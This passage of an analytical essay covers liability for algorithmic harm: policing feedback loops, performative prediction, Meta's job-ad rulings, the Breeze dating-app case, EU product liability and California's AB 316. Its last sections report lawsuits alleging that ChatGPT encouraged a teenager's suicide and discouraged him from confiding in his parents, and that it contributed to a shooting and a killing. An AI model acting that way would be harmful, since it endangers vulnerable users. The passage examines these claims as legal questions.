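Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South, perhaps because more officers used to work in North. A new program sends every patrol to whichever district has more recorded offences. The patrols find 10 offences a day, and the police add these to the records that the program uses the next day.

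After ten days, North has 160 recorded offences and South has 40. The patrols would have found just as many new offences in South, but they went only to North, so all the new records come from there and the program appears to have predicted well.

The original gap of 20 offences was exogenous, since neither the program nor its developer had any part in it. The gap is now 120, and the patrol rule produced the other 100. If the number of offences found is proportional to the number of patrols, other rules would have given different records from the same start:

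| Where patrols go | North after ten days | South after ten days | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where records are higher | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| In proportion to records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Half to each district | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Only the last rule moves the records towards the truth. Patrolling in proportion to records preserves the old error indefinitely. The outcome also depends on the old records, because the first rule would have sent every patrol to South if South had started with 60 offences. The size of the initial gap hardly matters under that rule, since records of 51 and 49 would have become 151 and 49.

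*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a feedback loop in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for each offence recorded in one district and a black ball for each offence recorded in the other. Every day we draw a ball at random, send an officer to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds an offence, we add another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of the recorded offences, so the district with fewer records still gets some patrols.

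Even so, the program never learns that the districts are equal. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, this distribution has a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the long-run share will probably fall between 50 and 70 per cent. With 6 red and 4 black balls, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 15 points, so the long-run share could easily be 40 or 80 per cent.

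The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding an offence in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, the program eventually sends essentially every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, starting with 609 and 379 recorded incidents in the two districts that had the most. Estimates of drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but it got all of them when only the offences that officers discovered went into the urn.

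These are simulations, and a real police department also learns about crime from residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports reduced the distortion but did not remove it, even when they generously assumed that people everywhere report crime at its true rate.

They also propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of the offences officers discover in the district they visit more often. If officers go to one of two districts 90 per cent of the time, the police would discard 90 per cent of the offences officers discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. With equal crime, both districts then add records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The correction filters the data before they reach the program, so a police department could apply it without seeing the vendor's code.

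It would not help North and South. Since patrols always go to North, the police would have to discard everything they found there and would still learn nothing about South. Somebody would first have to send some patrols to South.

The vendor can fairly blame the old records for where patrols go on the first day. By the tenth day, it also has to explain why it sold a program that treats the results of its own recommendations as independent evidence of crime. The department shares the responsibility because it decides whether to follow the recommendations and what to record. Since researchers have published the problem and a partial remedy, neither the vendor nor the department could easily claim today that the problem was unforeseeable.

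### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In the policing example, the program changes which offences the police record, while the amount of crime stays the same. A prediction can also change the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

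The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied whether a public forecast can come true when people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, introduces the idea through their work.

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, $D$, and looks for the model with the smallest error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace $D$ with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results when people make decisions using a model with settings $\theta$. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

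$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is a case, such as a borrower and whether they repay, and $\ell$ measures the model's error on that case. Because $\theta$ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it predicts.

Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. If $f$ is the predicted chance of default, the actual chance is

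$$p = 0.10 + 0.5f.$$

The bank starts with records of ordinary loans, so it predicts a default rate of 10 per cent. It raises the interest rate accordingly, and 15 per cent of borrowers default. It retrains the model on these results, predicts 15 per cent, raises the interest rate again and sees 17.5 per cent default. The predictions keep rising in ever smaller steps towards 20 per cent, where the predicted and actual default rates agree.

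Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on the data it produces yields the same model. An auditor who compared this model's predictions with outcomes would find them accurate. Yet half of the defaults would not have occurred at the ordinary interest rate, so the bank can't defend the higher rate as only a response to existing risks.

Retraining does not always lead to stable predictions. If each point of predicted risk added a full point of actual risk, the predictions would rise by 10 points every round until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure has certain mathematical properties.

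A stable model is not necessarily the best one either. If we measure error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the model with the lowest performative risk in this example predicts no defaults. The bank then charges everyone the ordinary interest rate, 10 per cent of borrowers default, and the average error is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model. The model's predictions are 10 percentage points too low, but its error is smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people default. The bank would never find this model by retraining, since the first new records would lead the bank to predict 10 per cent again. The bank might also prefer the higher interest rate for profit, which this measure of error leaves out.

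### Which changes did the model cause?

Borrowers may also default more often because of a recession. Researchers use the term "concept drift" for a change over time in the pattern that a program has to learn, whatever the cause. Perdomo and colleagues exclude outside causes by assuming that a model would produce the same data no matter when people deployed it. This assumption makes their theorems possible, but a bank in a recession needs a way to tell which defaults its model caused.

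*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) examines how to detect when a model's own predictions cause drift in a data stream. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites work by Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner on estimating such effects without a randomised trial, and other work on monitoring risk predictions that influence outcomes.

A randomised trial is the simplest method to understand. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted last year, before the bank had a program. This year the bank uses the program's interest rates for a randomly chosen half of similar borrowers and charges the other half the ordinary rate. If 25 per cent of the first half and 15 per cent of the second default, the program caused about 10 points of the first half's 15-point increase, and something else, such as the recession, caused the other 5. Without the second half, nobody could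 tell how much of the increase the program caused.

The trial could still mislead us if the two halves affected each other, for example if defaults among the first half lowered house prices for everyone. A more common problem is that only the company can run the trial. An outsider who suspects that a platform changes its users' behaviour usually can't control what it shows them.

### How far can a platform steer people?

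Some companies can change people's behaviour much more than others. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this. For each action $f$ that a firm could take, such as introducing a new ranking program, we compare each person's data now, $z(u)$, with what their data would be after the action, $z_f(u)$. Performative power is the largest average difference that any available action would make:

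$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\bigr],$$

where $U$ is the set of people, $F$ is the set of actions and "dist" is whatever measure of difference we choose.

Suppose a video platform changes its ranking, and half its viewers watch ten minutes more of some kind of video each day while the other half watch ten minutes less. Total viewing stays the same, but the average change is ten minutes when increases and decreases are counted alike. The platform's performative power is at least ten minutes, and higher if another action would have a larger effect, so an investigator can establish a minimum by studying a single action. Hardt and colleagues suggest studying what happens when a platform moves an item to a more prominent position, which doesn't require access to the platform's code.

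Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning from steering. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from the behaviour it observes. A firm with a lot of it can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, for example by recommending addictive videos or rewarding creators who make every video alike. Competition limits this power. In their simplified model, a monopoly can have considerable performative power, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none, because users who dislike a change can leave.

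Performative power gives us a way to test the claim that a platform merely reflects its users' choices. If no change to its ranking would affect what people watch, the claim is probably right. If small changes have large effects, the platform can't treat what people watch as given. But performative power measures what a firm could do, which may be more than it has done, and it doesn't settle which way the firm ought to steer people. It also depends on which of the firm's possible actions we count. A platform would have less power if we counted only changes that left its revenue intact, and we would need a reason for counting only those.

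### Who sees a job advertisement?

An employer who advertises on a social network chooses a target audience, and the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. The platform typically runs an automatic auction for each viewing, based on advertisers' bids and how likely the user is to respond. If far more men than women see the advertisement, the platform can attribute the difference to other advertisers' bids or to users' behaviour.

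Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), found some support for blaming the market. They studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was open to both sexes. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. The women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women did not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed it to competition among other advertisers, which makes young women more expensive to reach. A program designed to get the most for an advertiser's money therefore shows the advertisement to more men.

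We can see what the platform still controls from an example with invented prices. Suppose an employer has £120 to spend on an advertisement that costs 10 pence to show to a man and 12 pence to show to a woman.

| How the program spends £120 | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cheaply as possible | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Half on each sex | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Equal numbers of each sex | 545 | 545 | 1,090 |

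Other advertisers cause the difference in price, which is the same in every row. The platform's spending rule determines how much that difference affects who sees the job. The employer would get only 10 fewer viewings with equal numbers than with equal spending, but 110 fewer than with the cheapest rule.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues looked for causes within the platform in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs, all with the same neutral targeting. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent black for jobs at taxi companies.

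To find out whether viewers' reactions caused the skew, they also ran advertisements with pictures so transparent that people saw only a blank space, though software could still read them. The audiences were skewed in much the same way as with visible pictures. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's system must have analysed the pictures and predicted who would be interested. It may have learned to do so from other people's earlier clicks, so users' behaviour could still have been part of the cause.

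These findings are compatible. Ali and colleagues also found that raising the daily budget lowered the share of men in the audience, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach. But price alone can't explain why ads for one job went mostly to men and ads for another mostly to women, because it would have left men overrepresented in both audiences.

### The Dutch ruling against Meta

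On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The campaign group Global Witness and the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint.

Global Witness had tested the system by buying advertisements itself. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and looked at the audiences after about a week, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports the results for six countries, including the Netherlands. The audience was 91 per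 cent male for mechanics' jobs and 79 per cent female for preschool teachers' jobs. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, published by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, mentions a more extreme result, an audience for receptionists' jobs that was 97 per cent female.

Global Witness could observe the audiences but not the reasons for them. Still, the results are hard to explain by price alone, because the imbalance ran in opposite directions for different jobs.

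Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. It had also said publicly that it did not let employers target job advertisements by gender. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that this restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. The restriction covers only what employers do, so Meta's own system can still sort the audience afterwards. It also prevents an employer who notices the imbalance from correcting it by paying to show the advertisement to more women. Responding to an earlier British complaint by Global Witness, a Facebook spokesperson had said that the system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most.

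That defence treats interest as something the system discovers. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the algorithm learns from users' clicks, and Meta accepted that the data it learns from can include gender. A small difference in clicks can then produce a large difference in who sees an advertisement. Suppose 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women would click on a mechanic's vacancy. If 500 men and 500 women see it, we can expect 15 men and 10 women to click. If 1,000 men see it instead, we can expect 30 clicks. The platform gains five clicks, but the ten interested women never see the job. Since they can't click on it, the system also gets no new evidence of their interest, just as the police program got no new evidence about South.

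Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* reports the Institute's finding that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them, but Meta had not shown that it did so. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the complainants also alleged age discrimination, which the Institute did not find.

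The Institute could reach this conclusion without deciding where the stereotypes came from. Meta didn't create the belief that mechanics are men, and the users whose clicks reflected it may have done nothing wrong. But Meta ran the system that turned those clicks into different opportunities, and it had the data to check the result. Meta could probably have changed something, too. MediaLaws describes an American settlement in which Facebook had to develop a new system to address discrimination in how its algorithm delivered housing ads.

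The Institute's decisions are advisory, so Meta was not bound to comply. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the Défenseur des Droits, France's independent rights watchdog, then ruled on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's treatment of its users was indirect discrimination based on sex. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the watchdog gave Meta three months to make its display of job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Anadolu Ajansı's account, published a year later, describes both decisions and mentions no appeal against either.

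### A dating app that reported itself

The Institute had already considered users' preferences in a September 2023 case about Breeze, a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how the app works. Breeze shows each user a handful of profiles a day. If two people like each other, the app arranges a date at a bar or restaurant and charges them for it. Its algorithm predicts matches from the text of people's profiles and from users' past likes. The algorithm has no access to photographs, and Breeze doesn't ask about ethnicity.

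Some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze suspected that its algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often. Breeze believed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. If so, dark-skinned users would get fewer likes, because most users were light-skinned, and the algorithm would show them less often, because it favoured profiles more likely to match. Breeze asked the Institute whether it was allowed to correct this.

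The Institute said that users are legally free to prefer dates of a certain ethnicity. It nevertheless concluded that Breeze's matching was indirect discrimination, because an apparently neutral practice put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage. Breeze was therefore required, not just permitted, to prevent this effect. In the Institute's view, doing so would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

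The evidence was weaker than in Meta's case. The Institute accepted Breeze's own assumptions, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that establishing that dark-skinned users were worse off would require a statistical analysis. The Institute also left open whether the discrimination was illegal. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but Breeze had come for advice and offered no such justification. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had one. Finding people dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably produces more matches than random suggestions would. The hardest question would be whether another workable algorithm could do this with less harm to dark-skinned users.

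Breeze's algorithm may also have exaggerated its users' preferences. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention popularity bias, the tendency of recommendation programs to show popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Suppose a typical user would like 30 of every 100 light-skinned profiles and 20 of every 100 dark-skinned ones. If the app could predict only these averages and always showed the profiles most likely to get a like, its ranking rule would turn this moderate preference into exclusion, and the user would see no dark-skinned people.

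The bias could then grow. If dark-skinned users left the app because nobody saw their profiles, an even larger share of its members would be light-skinned, and the predicted chance of a match would fall further for the dark-skinned users who remained. The bias would have started with other people's preferences, but Breeze's design would now be one of its causes.

### When should a platform follow its users' preferences?

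A platform that corrects for users' choices may override preferences that deserve respect. People have good reason to want control over whom they date, and a matchmaker that ignored what its clients wanted would be useless. If a user tells an app that she wants a partner who shares her religion, and it keeps showing her people who don't for the sake of balance, she has a fair complaint.

This argument is strongest when the platform follows what a person has said or done, and much weaker when it predicts their interests from other people's behaviour. The ten women who would have clicked on the mechanic's vacancy wanted to see it. Hiding it from them because most women would have ignored it does not respect their preferences, and showing it to them overrides nobody's choice.

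Changing what people see also leaves the choice to them. A woman who sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job can scroll past it, and a Breeze user can decline any profile. Users give up more when there are few places to fill. Suppose Breeze shows the typical user five profiles a day. If all five were of light-skinned people, the user would like 1.5 of them on average. Replacing one with a dark-skinned person's profile would reduce that to 1.4. The user would like one fewer profile every ten days, while dark-skinned people would go from never appearing to making up a fifth of the profiles. That seems reasonable, but it would be less so if the user had almost no interest in the profiles the app added.

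Preferences about jobs and dates also affect other people differently. Nobody is entitled to a date with a particular person, so a user who acts on a preference for one ethnicity may wrong no one. But a company that organises access to dates or jobs for thousands of people does something no single user does. Even if each user is free to choose, it doesn't follow that the company is free to use their combined choices to decide who gets seen. This remains true when the preferences come from structural injustice that the company did not create.

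A platform might object that correcting its ranking also steers people, and that it shouldn't try to improve their tastes. This objection has some force, especially when a platform tries to change whom people find attractive. But Perdomo and colleagues list recommendations among the predictions that shape preferences. If they are right, a platform with high performative power already influences what its users like, and leaving the ranking alone would not return them to preferences they had formed without it. The platform can explain how it ranks things and let people state what they want.

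Breeze also has to decide how much to correct. It could show light-skinned and dark-skinned members equally often, which would remove the disadvantage its ranking added by magnifying users' preferences. But if those preferences stayed the same, 100 viewings would still bring a light-skinned member 30 likes and a dark-skinned member 20. To compensate for the preferences and give both members 30 likes, Breeze would have to show the dark-skinned member 150 times.

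Breeze can't clearly tell which option to choose from the Institute's distinction between a more equal position and a privileged one, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that current law has no rules for measuring discrimination in digital systems. The Institute has been stricter about explicit preferences for one group. In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Institute rejected the scheme and approved it only after the university restricted it to disciplines in which fewer than 35 per cent of academics were women. Equal viewings are easier to defend than equal likes, because Breeze can provide them without assuming that its users ought to have chosen differently. Extra viewings would need a further argument, for instance that they make up for the period when the app hid dark-skinned members.

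## How does the law decide what a developer controls?

The Dutch institute that ruled against Meta can only give advice, but a court can make a developer pay for harm. Since almost every defendant can name some outside causes, the court needs rules for deciding which ones count.

Suppose a developer sells clinics a program that recommends doses of a blood thinner, which prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The program recommends twice the safe dose for patients with weak kidneys, and one of them has a brain bleed. The recommendation is a but-for cause of the injury, as are the patient's weak kidneys and the clinic's decision to buy the program. A court has to decide which of these causes make someone liable.

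### Foreseeability and intervening causes

If the patient sues for negligence, he has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. As with moral blame, the developer need not have foreseen this particular patient, only this kind of harm. Weak kidneys are common among people who take blood thinners, so the developer should have expected them and isn't excused by having no control over them.

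An intervening cause is an event that follows the defendant's conduct and helps to bring about the harm. It generally breaks the chain of legal causation only if it was unforeseeable. If a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds when the program expects kilograms, the developer may well remain liable, because people often make this mistake and the program could have flagged the number. If an intruder changes the patient's records to kill him, a court is more likely to hold only the intruder liable, unless the developer had left the records unprotected.

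OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used both ideas in a federal lawsuit in Florida. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The first argument depends partly on what the gunman told the chatbot. If his messages revealed a plan, the court may have to decide whether a company knows what is on its servers when no employee has read it.

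The same act can be an intervening cause in one lawsuit and the injury itself in another. The Daily Journal (2026) describes two cases about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide. On 13 April 2026 the federal judge refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one, because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve every issue. He did not rule on liability.

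Comparative fault reduces compensation when the victim was also careless. Suppose the bleed costs the patient $200,000, and he had ignored the clinic's question about whether he took aspirin. If a jury finds him 30 per cent at fault, he recovers $140,000. The jury considers both causation and how badly each party behaved, so its percentages differ from the causal shares that researchers have tried to measure.

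Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the patient doesn't win automatically. In a claim over a product, he still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. An excuse can therefore fail in one kind of claim and succeed in another, as this comparison with the European Union's new rules on defective products shows:

| The developer's excuse | Negligence | The new European rules |
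|---|---|---|
| "We took reasonable care" | Defeats the claim | Irrelevant |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this use" | Can defeat the claim | Can help to show that the product was not defective |
| "Someone else also contributed" | Can break the chain or reduce the developer's share | Does not reduce what the victim can recover |
| "The victim was partly at fault" | Usually reduces compensation | Can reduce or remove compensation |

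### Control in the European directive

The new rules, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Directives work through national law, and member states have until the same day to pass the laws this one requires, so an injured person's rights will also depend on whether their country has passed them.

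Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and personal data. It does not list the loss of a job or a loan as damage. Ben, whom the hiring tool rejected, and the refused borrowers in group B would therefore need to use discrimination law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

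A manufacturer, which here includes a software developer, has control when it modifies the product or adds a component, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control when it can supply software updates, either itself or through a third party, even if it never does. If the developer could have sent the clinics an update, it can't treat everything the program did after the sale as outside its control.

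Control also affects which point in time a court uses to decide whether a product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court normally considers what people could expect when the product went on the market. But if the manufacturer kept control after that, the court looks instead at when the manufacturer gave up control. If a program still receives updates, the manufacturer may still control it when somebody gets hurt.

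When assessing a product's safety, the court must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings and left an executive waiting, could not defend against a claim merely by proving that the lift behaved well on the day it was installed. (The executive would still get no compensation under the directive, because it doesn't cover a missed meeting.) However, a product doesn't become defective just because a better version appears later.

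### One fault, two origins

Article 11 of the European Union's directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Software developers will often be unable to use this exemption, because it doesn't apply if the source of the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a connected digital service or a substantial modification.

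Suppose the dosing program is safe when the developer launches it in January 2027. An update in March 2028 makes it double the dose for patients with weak kidneys, and in April a patient has a bleed. The developer can prove the program was safe at launch, but that proof doesn't help the developer because its own update introduced the defect.

The developer might rely on another exemption, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Showing that its own staff were unaware of the problem isn't enough, because the test is what anyone could have known. If testing the update on records of patients with weak kidneys would have revealed the fault, the exemption doesn't apply. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this exemption, or deny it for specific categories of products if they can justify doing so in the public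 interest.

Now suppose there was no update. A chain of clinics retrained its copy of the program on its own patients' records, without the developer's consent, and sold the result to other clinics. The retrained program makes the same error. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. The retraining probably meets this test, so the chain is liable, and the developer can probably show that the defect arose later and outside its control.

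The result changes if the developer gave the chain a retraining tool and permission to use it. The developer then consented to the modification, which brings it within the developer's control. The main possibilities are:

| Why the program doubles the dose | Developer | Chain of clinics |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's update | Liable | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| The developer failed to send a necessary update | Liable | Not liable as a manufacturer |
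| The chain retrained it with the developer's consent | Probably liable | Probably not liable as a manufacturer |
| The chain retrained it without consent and sold it | Probably not liable | Liable as a manufacturer |

Some cases fall between these rows. If the developer can still send updates to the retrained copy, it may control the product even though it didn't control the retraining. A patient could then argue that the developer should have sent a correction, especially if it knew about the danger. The outcome is also unclear if the chain keeps the retrained program for its own use. The directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product not yet placed on the market, so the patient would have to argue that the retrained program is a new product. A chain that sells the program under its own name counts as a manufacturer, whoever did the retraining.

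Patients usually can't tell whether an update or a customer's retraining caused an error. Under the directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The developer may rebut these presumptions. Trade secrets don't block disclosure, though the court can keep them confidential.

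Patients also don't have to wait while companies argue over their shares. Suppose the injury costs €200,000, and the fault lies partly in the developer's program and partly in a component from another firm. The patient can recover the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can then claim a share from the other. The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor also failed to notice the double dose. A method for dividing responsibility, such as the Shapley value, could at most help the companies agree on their shares.

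### Duties before anyone gets hurt

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one professionally. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, must manage the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Deployers must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

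The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most duties concerning high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

Breaking such a duty could also affect a later claim for compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

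### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, mentions no case in which the defence that the bill bars had succeeded. Its example of an attempt to use the defence comes from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal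 in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They said they understood its aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or to somebody else's fault. The final law expressly protects such evidence, which the earlier version didn't mention, and this answers most of their objection.

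AB 316 therefore still allows developers to make most arguments about outside causes. The developer of the dosing program can argue that the clinic entered the wrong weight, that a supplier provided false data, or that the patient would have had the bleed on a normal dose. The argument that society is biased fits less well, because society is not a person or entity whose fault a jury could compare with the developer's. A developer could raise it only as evidence on another point, such as causation.

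The law may be hard to apply when a developer says, "The program taught itself to do this, and nobody could have predicted it." The claim that the program taught itself looks like the barred defence, but the rest of the statement is evidence about foreseeability. A developer in a Californian court could therefore still use Matthias's argument that manufacturers can't predict what a learning machine will do. The developer would have to use it to show that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm, and couldn't win just by pointing to the machine's independence. AB 316 also leaves the plaintiff's burden of proof unchanged, as one of the bill's supporters acknowledged to the committee.

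### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. They blame the model's humanlike manner and tendency to flatter, and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Fortune, 2025).

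In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI pointed to several outside causes. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the service. According to Asianet Newsable, the company noted that its terms restrict use by under-18s and forbid content about self-harm, and it cited a clause limiting its liability.

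The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He said OpenAI had rushed the model to market without full testing, and had twice changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT had to engage in discussions of self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, OpenAI (2025) objects that the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that need more context.

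The evidence about Adam's earlier condition is relevant to causation but can't settle it alone. Someone at high risk can still survive if a conversation goes another way, so a court would have to consider what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had responded differently. As with the patients with weak kidneys, a developer doesn't make these users vulnerable but can expect to have some. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. That figure became public only after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew beforehand.

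The claim of unforeseeable use seems weaker, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The referrals to crisis resources may show that a safeguard was working, but they also suggest that the system had detected the danger more than 100 times. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to treat his conduct as outside its system, particularly if the chatbot's replies influenced what he wrote next.

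In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among these cases. The order was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation was continuing on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33.

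A central issue in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would mean that strict product liability does not apply and the families must prove fault. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically treated software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. In Europe, the new directive defines software as a product.

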